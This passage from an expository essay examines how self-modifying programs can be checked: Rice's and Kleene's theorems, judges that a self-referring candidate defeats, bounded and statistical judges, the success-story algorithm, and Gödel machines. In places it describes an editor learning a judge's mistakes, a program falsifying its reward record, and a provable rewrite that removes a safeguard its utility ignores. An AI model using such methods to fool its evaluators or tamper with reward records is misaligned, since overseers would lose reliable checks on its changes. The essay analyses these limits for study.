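Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on equating information with skill. *Complexity and Intelligence* lists the argument from complexity among the Gödel-inspired challenges to self-improving minds. The argument requires that a program which models the world better must have higher complexity, and *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* rejects this premise. One counterexample is *Levin search*, which runs every possible program in parallel, gives shorter programs more time, and checks their answers.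 A short program can do this, and it will eventually solve any problem that has a solution a computer can check.

The bound does matter for some skills. According to the same discussion, a program must be highly complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. This is because, for any program that always predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can define a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program gets every bit wrong, although describing the sequence takes only the program and a few extra instructions. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself, and for a closed program this remains true after a billion rewrites.

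Few real tasks use sequences designed to defeat one particular predictor. In many fields, the answer has a short description but is hard to find. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes a hypothetical closed system that works on mathematics. An agent writes proofs, a proof checker verifies them, and the agent receives a reward for each new theorem it proves from a list. It also collects reusable lemmas. Eventually it might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

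If a proof exists, it can be described very briefly as the first text, in order of length, that the checker accepts as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A program that tried every text in turn would find it, but far too slowly to be useful. The lemmas and better methods of Schaul's agent could make the search feasible while adding almost nothing to the agent's Kolmogorov complexity. A low limit on information therefore still allows a very large gain in ability.

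### Does unfreezing a part always help?

Schaul also gives a general argument for letting a program change more of itself. A program's fixed structure limits how good it can eventually become. If the program becomes able to change one of its fixed parts, it can still leave that part as it was, so its best possible performance cannot fall.

In symbols, let a be the settings of everything the program can already change, let v be the present value of the frozen part, and let J(a, v) be the program's performance. Then

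max over a and w of J(a, w) ≥ max over a of J(a, v),

because w, the new value of the part, may equal v. The two sides can also be equal. If a sorter already uses the fewest comparisons possible, making its editor changeable will not reduce the number further.

The argument is sound, but it compares the best settings available, not the settings the program will reach. Schaul acknowledges that "learning dynamics" could get in the way. For example, ten more yes-or-no settings multiply the number of combinations by 1,024, so a search that tries the same number of combinations covers a much smaller share of them. The program could also damage its editor and be unable to restore it. When Lenat let Eurisko rewrite its control loops, the program's best possible performance cannot have fallen, but the changes it actually made introduced bugs.

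Lu measured a small example of this difference. Each program in the experiment had to identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher twelve questions. Asking them in a good order let the program become certain about the most common inputs early. The common inputs changed after three of the six rounds. Lu measured the average share of inputs, weighted by frequency, that each program was certain about before its final question.

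The share was 9% for a program with a frozen order of questions and 50% for one that kept revising its order. A third program, which used a simple fixed method to choose the questions afresh from a sample of the current inputs, reached 53% and took about a ninth of the computing time. All three programs identified the rule after twelve questions.

The revising program did much better than the frozen order, but it did not beat a good fixed rule. Before the inputs changed, it had also accepted edits that raised its score on the sample without improving its true performance. Its edits could in principle have produced much the same orders as the fixed rule, but 64 attempts per round were not enough to find those edits.

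## Can a fixed test tell improvements from failures?

A stricter test might have rejected the useless edits that the revising program accepted in Lu's question-asking experiment, but it would also have rejected more real improvements. No test that always gives a result can avoid both errors for every possible program, but a test can avoid both within limits set in advance.

The judge in the sorting program never finishes if the proposed code loops forever on one of the test lists. A time limit of, say, a million steps per list guarantees that the judge halts, but it also makes the judge reject any correct program that needs more than that on one of the lists.

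### What no judge can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what programs compute, such as "sorts every list", rather than properties of their text or running time. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure that always halts can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem does not apply to "halts within a million steps on the list 3, 2, 1", because a judge can check that by running the program for a million steps.

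Suppose the editor proposes a fast sorting routine that returns a list unchanged if its length is an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. This routine sorts every list if Goldbach's conjecture is true and fails on some list if it is false. To judge the proposal correctly, the judge would have to settle the conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

A judge might still handle every proposal that anyone is likely to make. A second theorem, Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, helps show how an editor could aim a proposal at one particular judge. It states that for any mechanical procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program q that computes exactly what f(q) computes. A programmer can therefore write an instruction such as "take my own text and do the following with it", and some program will carry it out. The simplest examples are programs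 that print their own source code.

### A candidate that defeats its judge

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to prove that no judge that always halts is both sound and complete. Under their very simple scoring rule, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the current program.

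Suppose that some judge V always halts and is both sound and complete. Let the current program p be one that outputs 0, so that it scores 0. The candidate q works like this:

```
given the input 0:
    run V on the proposal to replace p with q
    if V accepts, output 0
    if V rejects, output 1
```

Kleene's theorem guarantees that q exists, even though its code refers to q itself. For any program e, let f(e) be the program that runs V on the proposal to replace p with e, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. We can produce f(e) by inserting the text of e into a template, so f is computable. By the theorem, some program q therefore computes the same thing as f(q), as the code above requires.

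Since V always halts, it either accepts q or rejects it:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0. This is no better than p, so V has accepted a failure and is not sound.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1. This is better than p, so V has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

Both cases contradict the assumption about V, so no such judge exists.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a procedure that takes any judge's code and produces a candidate that the judge gets wrong. The procedure works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others.

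The proof rules out only a judge that is both sound and complete. Either property is possible alone, since a judge that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

### Searching and tossing coins

A program could improve without judging every candidate correctly. It would be enough to find one improvement whenever the editor can produce one. Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure can always do this either, even if it can read the editor's code.

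In their construction, the editor's first proposal is a candidate q, and all its other proposals are copies of the current program p, which scores 0. When q runs, it computes which proposal the search procedure picks from this editor, then outputs 0 if the procedure picks q and 1 otherwise. If the procedure picks q, it has picked a failure, because q then scores 0. If it picks p, it gains nothing, and if it reports that there is no improvement, it misses q, which would have scored 1.

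A judge could toss coins so that candidates cannot predict its verdict, but it still could not both halt whatever the coins show and be right with probability at least 2/3 on every proposal. If it could, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept if the total is at least one half. The number of sequences is finite because the judge always halts. This program would be a sound and complete judge without randomness, which the earlier proof rules out.

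Repeating a random test makes it more reliable. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) considers checks that accept with probability at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. Taking the majority of N independent runs reduces the chance that the result differs from the check's more likely answer to at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs. But repetition doesn't change which cases the check tends to accept, so if it tends to accept a bad change, it will accept that change more consistently.

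Similarly, keeping the judge's code secret stops the editor from writing q directly, but q still exists, and the editor can learn to predict the judge's verdicts from past ones.

The theorems require the judge to be a program, so they do not cover a judge that consults a person. But a person would not necessarily do better, since a human reviewer could not determine whether the Goldbach sorter is correct either.

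### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a judge that works for every possible editor. If the editor can propose only certain kinds of change, a perfect judge may exist. For example, the three-number sorter compares and swaps items according to a table of pairs. If the editor can change only the table, the judge can run each new table on the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. A table that sorts all six will sort any three numbers, and its length is the number of comparisons. A judge that accepts a table exactly when it passes this test and is shorter than the current one is both sound and complete. However, under this restriction the program can never learn to sort four numbers.

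Even an unrestricted editor may never propose anything like q. The theorem shows that every judge is wrong about some candidate, but not how often such candidates turn up. An editor that learns what gets accepted is more likely to propose them, because it can find the judge's mistakes without understanding them.

The candidate q must also be able to run the judge and finish, and q's score must reflect that behaviour however long it lasts. A time limit prevents this.

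### Judges with limits

Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the judge uses a bounded score instead of the true score. The bounded score is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. The search procedure considers only the editor's first B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps to produce each one. It runs the current program and every proposal for up to T steps, then returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the current program.

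This procedure always halts. It returns only candidates with a higher bounded score, and it finds one if any of the B proposals qualifies and arrives in time. The self-referring candidate now scores 0 because running the whole search inside itself would take more than T steps. The limits can vary, as long as the procedure can calculate them before it starts testing.

With a time limit, the sorting judge is also sound and complete in this bounded sense. It accepts exactly those proposals that sort all its test lists within the limit and use fewer comparisons in total.

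A bounded judge can also give the editor useful information. In an experiment by Lu, each program combined eight yes-or-no inputs through seven gates, each of which could be AND, OR or XOR (one or the other, but not both). The editor had to choose gates that made the program match a hidden target, and the judge checked each proposal on all 256 input combinations.

An editor that went through the candidates in order needed 1,094 verdicts on average. After a failed proposal, a second editor also received an input that the proposal had got wrong, and it skipped every later candidate that got that input wrong. It needed about 10 verdicts, not counting the work of skipping candidates. Both editors could match all 2,187 possible targets. The editing rules determined which targets were within reach. When Lu let the editor change only four of the seven gates, it could match only 81 targets, however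 good its search.

### Accepted changes that make a program worse

A bounded judge can approve a long series of changes that each make the program worse. Moser and colleagues construct such a series with a set of tasks and a time limit. The true score is the number of tasks that the program eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number that it solves in time. Each new version solves one more task quickly and gives up on another that the previous version solved slowly. With ten tasks, the series runs as follows:

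| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The judge is sound and complete for the bounded score, and it accepts all five changes. None of these programs refers to the judge or is designed to deceive it.

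The same thing can happen to the sorter, whose current code sorts lists of any length. *Insertion sort*, which places each item among those already sorted and stops at the right position, often needs fewer comparisons. It makes 16 in total on the six orderings of three items, while the current code makes 18.

Suppose the editor's first rewrite uses insertion sort for lists of three items but returns lists of more than 900 items unchanged. The next rewrite also uses insertion sort for lists of four, and returns lists of more than 800 unchanged. After eight rewrites of this kind, the program uses insertion sort for every length from three to ten and no longer sorts lists of more than 200 items. The judge has accepted every rewrite because each one reduced the number of comparisons on the judge's own lists.

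Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a small limit for routine decisions and occasionally retesting with a larger one. For the sorter, a single test on a list of 1,000 items would reveal the damage from the first rewrite. It is unknown how much damage could build up between such tests if the editor adapts to their timing.

### Judges that work from data

The sorting judge can at least test a program on every ordering of up to ten items. A judge of image-recognition programs has only a sample of images, and a candidate can do well on a sample by luck. The more candidates it tests, the more likely it is that a useless one passes. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing and the editor proposes 40 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

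Gains on some tests can also hide losses on others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* analyses a judge that requires a gain of at least τ on a share w of its test suite, and allows scores on the rest to shift by at most δ on average. Leaving aside measurement error, a change that passes is sure to raise the average over the whole suite if

τ > δ(1 − w)/w.

If w is 0.1 and δ is one percentage point, the gain must exceed nine percentage points. The guarantee covers only the tests in the suite.

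*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a program that changes itself can still learn reliably from a sample. The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of a family of prediction rules, which is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "yes if x is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but no threshold gives "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger. A family with a very high VC dimension can fit chance patterns in a sample as easily as the real pattern.

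Wang and colleagues consider the family of all prediction rules that a program could reach by changing itself. They prove that this family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A family is learnable if, for any desired accuracy, some sample size is large enough for every source of data. It is not enough for each version of the program to have a finite VC dimension, because the whole family's can still be infinite. This happens if the program uses polynomials and can keep raising their degree.

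Wang and colleagues turn this into a judge with two conditions. Before looking at the validation data, the designer chooses a family of rules with a VC dimension of at most K, and the judge rejects any change that leaves this family. A change must also reduce the error measured on the validation data by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is large enough that, with high probability, measured and true error differ by at most ε for every rule in the family. If a change passes, then

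true error of new ≤ measured error of new + ε
≤ measured error of old − ε − τ
≤ true error of old − τ.

Every accepted change therefore reduces the true error by at least τ. The judge can use the same validation data repeatedly because ε already covers every rule it could accept.

The drawback is that the judge rejects many real improvements. For n validation cases, ε is roughly proportional to √(K/n). If we ignore the constant and a small logarithmic term, ε is 0.1 when K is 100 and n is 10,000. The judge then rejects any change that reduces the measured error by less than 20 percentage points. With a million cases, the threshold is still 2 points.

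The theorem shows when a guarantee is possible, but a program may succeed without one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case bounds of this kind predict. Their guarantee also requires data drawn independently from an unchanging source, and a judge that stays fixed or changes only in ways that preserve the cap.

### A budget for mistakes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the probability that a program ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. The method requires statistical evidence that a change is useful, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, after which it is named, requires a formal proof.

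Their judge starts with a total risk δ, such as 5%, and gives part of it to each test. One possible share for test number k is

α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).

For a δ of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. If each test's probability of accepting a non-improvement is at most its share, the probability of ever accepting one is at most δ. A test uses up its share even if the candidate fails. Each test must use new data, drawn after the editor has settled on the candidate. The program must also be unable to change the evaluator or the record of the budget.

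One test works like a series of bets. The judge starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets a fraction of it that the candidate will beat the current program. If the fraction is a fifth, a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. The judge accepts the candidate if the money reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the current program, the money does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To limit the risk of accepting such a candidate to 2.5%, the judge sets the target at 40 units, which takes at least 21 wins to reach. The judge can check the total at any point without increasing this risk.

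Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that calculates integrals by dividing an interval into parts. The program could change the number of parts, and its score was the share of 36 integrals that it got right to within 0.001. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds. A judge that accepted any change with a better score on eight sampled integrals accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of trials. The judge with a risk budget accepted no harmful changes, and the average final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A judge that allowed a 5% risk on every test, with no overall budget, also made no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations, so the benefit in this experiment came from the careful testing rather than the budget.

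In simulations with known effects, the budget reduced errors. The share of trials with at least one false acceptance fell from between 3.35% and 3.95% to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, which do little damage. The budget also blocked real improvements. In one setting where all the available improvements were small, the judge accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per trial with the budget and 1.30 without it.

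This happens because the risk allowed for each test keeps shrinking. With one small improvement and at most 512 observations, the betting test had a 28.7% chance of accepting the improvement at a risk of 5%. At the tenth test under the budget, the chance was 4.6%. No other test with the same data and risk could have exceeded 14.6%.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier. The editor trained three copies of the current network at different learning rates and proposed the best one. In the first round, the judge compared the proposal with the current network on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The new network alone was right on 3,941 of them and the old one alone on 954, so the judge accepted the change. The next proposal had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development data, but on 25,000 new draws it won on 401 images and lost on 405, so the judge rejected it. In a final check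 on separate images, it was only 0.04 points ahead of the current network, so the program lost almost nothing by rejecting it. Two decisions are too few to measure the error rate. Wu and colleagues no longer count several gains from earlier training runs as certified improvements, because the recorded evidence does not support them.

A fixed budget can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test uses at most a fixed number of new win-or-lose observations, then with probability one the program accepts only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and improvements remain. Their bound is far too large to predict when the program will stop accepting changes. Collecting more data for later tests may avoid this limit.

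The guarantee also assumes that the test data still represent the program's work. An accepted change can alter that work, for example by attracting different users. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on the same budget and adds a correction for shifts that a change causes. According to Wu and colleagues, that paper does not prove that the full combination is safe.

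### Undoing changes afterwards

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed a test that evaluates changes after they have taken effect. Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* describes a program that can still undo any earlier change if its reward per unit of time has not increased since then.

The program saves whatever it needs to reverse each change. At certain times, the algorithm checks the changes that are still in place. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times of the surviving changes, from oldest to newest. The algorithm requires

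R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …

The average reward since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it, and the average since the oldest change must be higher than the average over the program's whole life. If any of these comparisons fails, the algorithm undoes the newest change and checks again.

Suppose a program earns 100 points in its first 100 hours, makes change A, and earns 150 points in the next 100 hours. It then makes change B and earns 120 points in the next 100. Its average is 1.23 points an hour overall, 1.35 since A, and 1.20 since B, so the algorithm undoes B and keeps A. If the program then earns only 20 points in the following 100 hours, its overall average is 0.975 and its average since A is 0.967, so the algorithm undoes A as well.

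A change therefore gets credit for later changes it made possible. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a better editor may bring no reward until it has produced a better solver. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes this way of assigning credit as a basis for "learning how to learn".

The algorithm does not have to predict what a program will do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. But it has only one history to learn from, so it keeps a bad change if the task becomes easier just afterwards, and may undo a good one if the task becomes harder. The record of reward must also be out of the program's reach, or a change could survive by falsifying it, much as H59 gained influence in Eurisko through false credit. *Goedel Machines* reports that learners using the algorithm solved a complex task in an unusually large environment, but notes that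 the algorithm only measures usefulness and does not necessarily lead to provably the best changes.

### Which mistake each judge makes

| Judge | Harm it can accept | Gains it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests with a time limit | Any damage outside the tests | Any gain outside the tests |
| Validation margin and capacity cap | Harm from an unlucky sample, with a small probability | Gains below the margin or outside the permitted family |
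| Risk budget | A non-improvement at some point in the run, with a probability of at most δ | Small gains, especially in later tests |
| Success-story algorithm | Any change, until a later check undoes it | Gains that arrive too late or coincide with a harder task |
| Formal proof | None, if the proof's assumptions hold | Improvements without a proof |

The statistical tests mostly err by rejecting improvements, while the success-story algorithm temporarily accepts some harmful changes. Which approach is better depends on whether the program can reverse a mistake. A sorting program's old code is easy to restore, and a wrongly rejected improvement may never come up again, so it makes sense to accept changes on trial. But restoring the code does not recover data that a faulty version has deleted, so when changes carry that kind of risk, it is better to reject some real improvements.

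## What does the Gödel machine leave unchanged?

A judge that requires formal proof accepts no harmful change as long as the proof's assumptions hold. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a design for a complete self-rewriting program with such a judge. The only hardwired parts are the hardware, its clock and the memory that receives inputs. The program can rewrite everything else, including the judge and the goal, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

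### The initial program

The machine runs once, for T time steps. As with the sorter, s(t) is the entire contents of its memory at step t, and the hardware turns each state into the next by a fixed rule F. Everything outside the machine is the environment, whose state is Env(t). The environment sends the machine inputs, some of which count as rewards.

The software, p, starts with two parts that run side by side. One is a solver, which interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a new program, called *switchprog*, and a proof that running it would be worthwhile.

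Proofs start from axioms that the programmer has stored in p. These describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- rewards and costs, such as a rule that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is 11
- whatever the programmer knows in advance about how the environment responds
- general mathematics, including arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of the memory, including the code of p
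- the utility function u, which is the machine's goal specification

It isn't circular for p to contain a description of p, for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from the present step t until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the bar means "given the present state of the memory and the environment". E_μ is an average over the environment's possible reactions, weighted by a probability distribution μ. If μ is unknown to the machine, the axioms give only a set of distributions that includes it. Searching for proofs can lower the function's value, because it takes time the machine could have spent earning rewards.

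### How the machine looks for a proof

Where Hutter's algorithm tries every proof in turn, Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that write proofs, which he calls *proof techniques*. This can be much faster, because a short program can write a long proof. A technique may read any part of the memory, but it can write only to a scratch area and through six special instructions:

- `get-axiom` adds an axiom to the current proof.
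- `apply-rule` derives a new theorem from two earlier ones.
- `delete-theorem` removes a theorem to free memory.
- `state2theorem` turns an observation of the memory into a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at a certain time.
- `set-switchprog` copies a program from the scratch area into switchprog.
- `check` tests whether the last theorem justifies a switch and, if so, makes the switch.

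None of these instructions can add an invalid step, so a finished proof needs no separate verification. With `state2theorem`, the machine can use information from its inputs or the result of a computation it has already run.

The searcher uses a version of Levin search, which gives each technique w a probability P(w) that is higher for shorter techniques. In phase i, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ·P(w) steps, so techniques get more time in later phases.

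### The target theorem

The `check` instruction accepts only theorems of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The *switchbit* is a bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs switchprog, and if it is 0, the machine carries on with p. t₁ is a particular time step in the near future. The symbol ⊕ means "with this change", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) is the memory at t₁ with the switchbit set to 1, whatever its real value. The theorem therefore means that, at t₁, the expected reward from switching is higher than from carrying on.

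The theorem refers to the future because checking it takes time. If too little time remains before t₁, `check` does nothing. Otherwise it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite p. A proof technique cannot set the switchbit or start switchprog in any other way.

### Optimal compared with what?

The right-hand side of the theorem includes both the old program's present performance and the chance that the machine will find something better if it keeps searching instead of switching.

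Suppose a Gödel machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. Program A would earn 2 points an hour but never search again. If the machine keeps searching, after 100 hours it will find program B, which earns 5 points an hour. Switching to A would earn 2,000 points, while searching for B would earn 100 + 900 × 5 = 4,600. The target theorem for A is therefore false, and the machine should keep searching. But if B would take 900 hours to find, searching for it would earn 900 + 100 × 5 = 1,400 points, and the machine should switch to A.

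Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, starting a proved switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce any alternative. In the second case, A is globally optimal, although B would earn 5,000 points if the machine could start it now. The switch is optimal relative to the utility function, the axioms, and whatever the present searcher would find later, so a mediocre rewrite can be optimal if the searcher is poor.

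The value of switching also depends on everything the successor does later, including its own rewrites. If a version of A kept the searcher and found B after 100 hours, it would earn 200 + 4,500 = 4,700 points, more than the 4,600 from carrying on. The same test can therefore judge changes to the solver, to the editor, and to the code that changes the editor. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all "meta-levels" into one. But the machine may have to prove something about the value of proofs its successor has not yet found, and Löb's theorem limits this kind of reasoning.

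### What the machine can rewrite

| Part | Can a proof technique change it? | Can a proved switch change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rule F, clock, input memory | No | No |
| Solver, proof searcher, `check` | No | Yes |
| Axioms, rules of inference, utility function | No | Yes |
| Current proof, switchbit | Only through the special instructions | Yes |
| Scratch area, switchprog | Yes | Yes |

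Nearly all the software is read-only during the search, but a proof can lift this protection. In one version of the design, the searcher also freezes each technique that has led to a successful switch. Later techniques may run a frozen technique or edit a copy of it, but not overwrite it. The searcher spends half its time building on the most recently frozen technique, so it can find later proofs faster even if its own code has not changed.

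No instruction can alter F, but the machine can act on the world through its outputs. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that proves it is worth spending 10 years building faster hardware.

Schmidhuber expects most rewrites to be small, such as speeding up part of the proof searcher, because their benefits are easier to prove. In one of his examples, the machine controls an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry. It can then make that change and decide the details later.

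The rule that every rewrite needs a proof is not an invariant of the Gödel machine, because the machine may delete its proof searcher. Schmidhuber's example is an environment in which the greatest reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, forever, and searching for proofs only slows this down. The proof that justifies the deletion covers the rest of the machine's life, because the target theorem compares total future reward. After the deletion, though, later changes don't need proofs of their own. If the successor rewrites itself by some other method, the only assurance is the original proof's forecast, which depends on the original axioms. If those axioms were wrong and the action stops producing reward, the machine no longer has a searcher to find something better.

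### Can the machine change its goal?

The machine can change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. For example, it could replace a formula with an equivalent one that is quicker to compute. Schmidhuber argues that the machine would not adopt a bogus utility function with huge rewards, because it would have to prove the change useful by its present function, which counts the rewards it will actually receive. After a legitimate change, the machine evaluates later changes by the new function.

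Schmidhuber also offers a version of the target theorem with ≥ in place of >. The machine then makes any change it can prove is no worse than carrying on, which protects its utility function less well. Suppose the rewards in the machine's last hour do not depend on anything it does. During that hour, switching to any other utility function has the same value as carrying on, so the machine may adopt an arbitrary new one.

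Both versions protect only what the utility function counts. If a safeguard takes up time and the function gives it no value, removing it can be a provable improvement.

### True but unprovable improvements

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine, which makes only the rewrites it can prove useful, must therefore ignore some useful ones, however much time it has. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

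This is a weak reply because people often adopt improvements on good evidence, without proof that they will help. The Gödel machine can use evidence too, but only if its axioms state how the evidence affects expected reward.

Schmidhuber has a better answer to the related objection from Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns programs that must work on infinitely many inputs, but a real machine receives only a limited number. For example, the sorting routine works on every list only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. On a machine whose memory holds at most a million items, the routine's correctness depends on the conjecture only for even numbers up to a million. A computer can check those in seconds, and the machine can use the result in a proof. The machine also does not have to calculate the exact utility of a change. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, it may be enough to show that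 the time saved exceeds the time needed to make the change.

### False axioms

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the closing time in the axioms is 8.30 but the shops close at 8, the machine can validly prove that it can buy food at 8.15 and still be wrong.

If the machine observes something that its axioms rule out, `state2theorem` adds a contradiction to the proof. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for any switchprog.

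Schmidhuber suggests using probabilities in the axioms. An axiom that gives an event a 99% chance is consistent with the event not happening. He thinks this may also be the most realistic way to describe the hardware, since all physical hardware makes errors. Probabilistic axioms avoid many contradictions, but wrong probabilities can still favour a bad rewrite. The initial axioms are part of the machine's trusted base, even though the machine may later replace them.

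### The cost of finding a proof

Schmidhuber proves that if a technique w can find a proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most about f/P(w) steps, where P(w) is the probability of w. If techniques are written in a language of 64 equally likely instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 1/64²⁰, so the bound is about 10³⁶ times f. Even if f were 1, no real computer could take that many steps in a useful time.

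Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine can improve its proof searcher, whereas Hutter's algorithm has a hardwired one and can never reduce its huge constant overheads. But the machine must find its first improvement with its original, slow searcher. He proposes giving it useful theorems as extra axioms, so that it does not have to prove them from scratch, but does not say which theorems to choose. When people objected that the theorem provers of the time needed human help, he replied that humans and Gödel machines face the same fundamental limits on finding proofs, which is little help to someone trying to build the machine.

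### Replacing proof with experience

Ten years later, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which Schmidhuber co-authored, stated that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine. It argued that the searcher needs either very powerful axioms, which the programmer would need great foresight to write, or a search that probably takes too much computation to be practical. It also criticised the design as too abstract to indicate which parts of a program to rewrite.

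Their own architecture, AERA, improves by adding and removing small pieces of code and observing the effects. Each piece, called a *model*, links a cause to an effect. If AERA observes the cause, the model predicts the effect. If the effect is a goal, the model outputs the cause as a possible subgoal. When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, AERA searches recent events for possible causes and creates new models from them.

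A model's reliability is

number of correct predictions / (total number of predictions + 1).

A model that has been right 9 times out of 10 scores 9/11, or 0.82. One that has been right 90 times out of 100 has the same success rate but scores 0.89. New models therefore start with little influence. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA stops acting on its predictions but continues to test them, so the model can recover. If its reliability falls below a lower threshold, AERA deletes it.

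With this formula alone, AERA would be slow to drop old models. After 900 correct predictions in a row, a model would need 900 failures to fall below 0.5. AERA therefore bases these decisions on a fixed number of predictions, so it can react when the environment changes.

AERA keeps more of its software permanently fixed than the Gödel machine does. It cannot rewrite its executive, the program that runs its models and creates new ones. The programmer supplies its highest goals, and Nivel and colleagues do not let the system rewrite how it manages these goals, because a change could let it escape its designers' constraints.

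Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA needs no protection against destructive rewrites, because each change is small and bad models lose influence. But AERA discovers that a model is bad only after the model has made mistakes, so this approach works best when mistakes do little harm. They also acknowledge that the rewrites would be useless if the environment were too deceptive or provided too little information.

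In two experiments, an AERA system called S1 watched two of its developers conduct interviews. In the first, the interviewer asked the other person to move objects on a table. After watching for about two and a half minutes, S1 could play either role without mistakes. In the second, the interviews were about recycling and used a vocabulary of 100 words. After watching for about 20 hours, S1 again made no mistakes in either role. It also interrupted an interviewee whose early answers were unusually long, a situation it had not seen before, because it predicted that the interview would overrun.

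These results show that S1 could learn a complicated task from a small initial program. Better models can help AERA focus on relevant events and so learn further models, but the results are weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement because they measure how well S1 conducted interviews, not whether its learning became faster. S1 also conversed with one of the people it had watched, and Nivel and colleagues say they have yet to show that the approach scales.

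### An equivalent program?

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) claim that the Gödel machine is equivalent to a form of their self-simulating program. Their program uses Kleene's recursion theorem to reconstruct its source code. It simulates this code for a limited number of steps, evaluates what happened, and outputs a modified version to run next.

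To match the Gödel machine, Zhang and colleagues make the evaluator accept a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of the target theorem and t₁ has not passed. The part that modifies the code becomes a proof searcher. They treat two systems as equivalent if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and behave identically between rewrites. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also applies to their program.

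The program includes Schmidhuber's proof search and acceptance test, so the equivalence is not surprising. The equivalence does not show that language models can improve in this way, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have the complete access to their own workings that the program requires.

The paper describes the axioms and utility function as read-only data. If this were strictly true, the equivalence would fail, because a Gödel machine can rewrite both after a suitable proof. But the paper adds that the program can rewrite the part of itself that contains the text of the axioms, and that only the evaluator protects this text. The protection is therefore the same as in Schmidhuber's design. The program cannot, however, rewrite the stream of rewards from outside.

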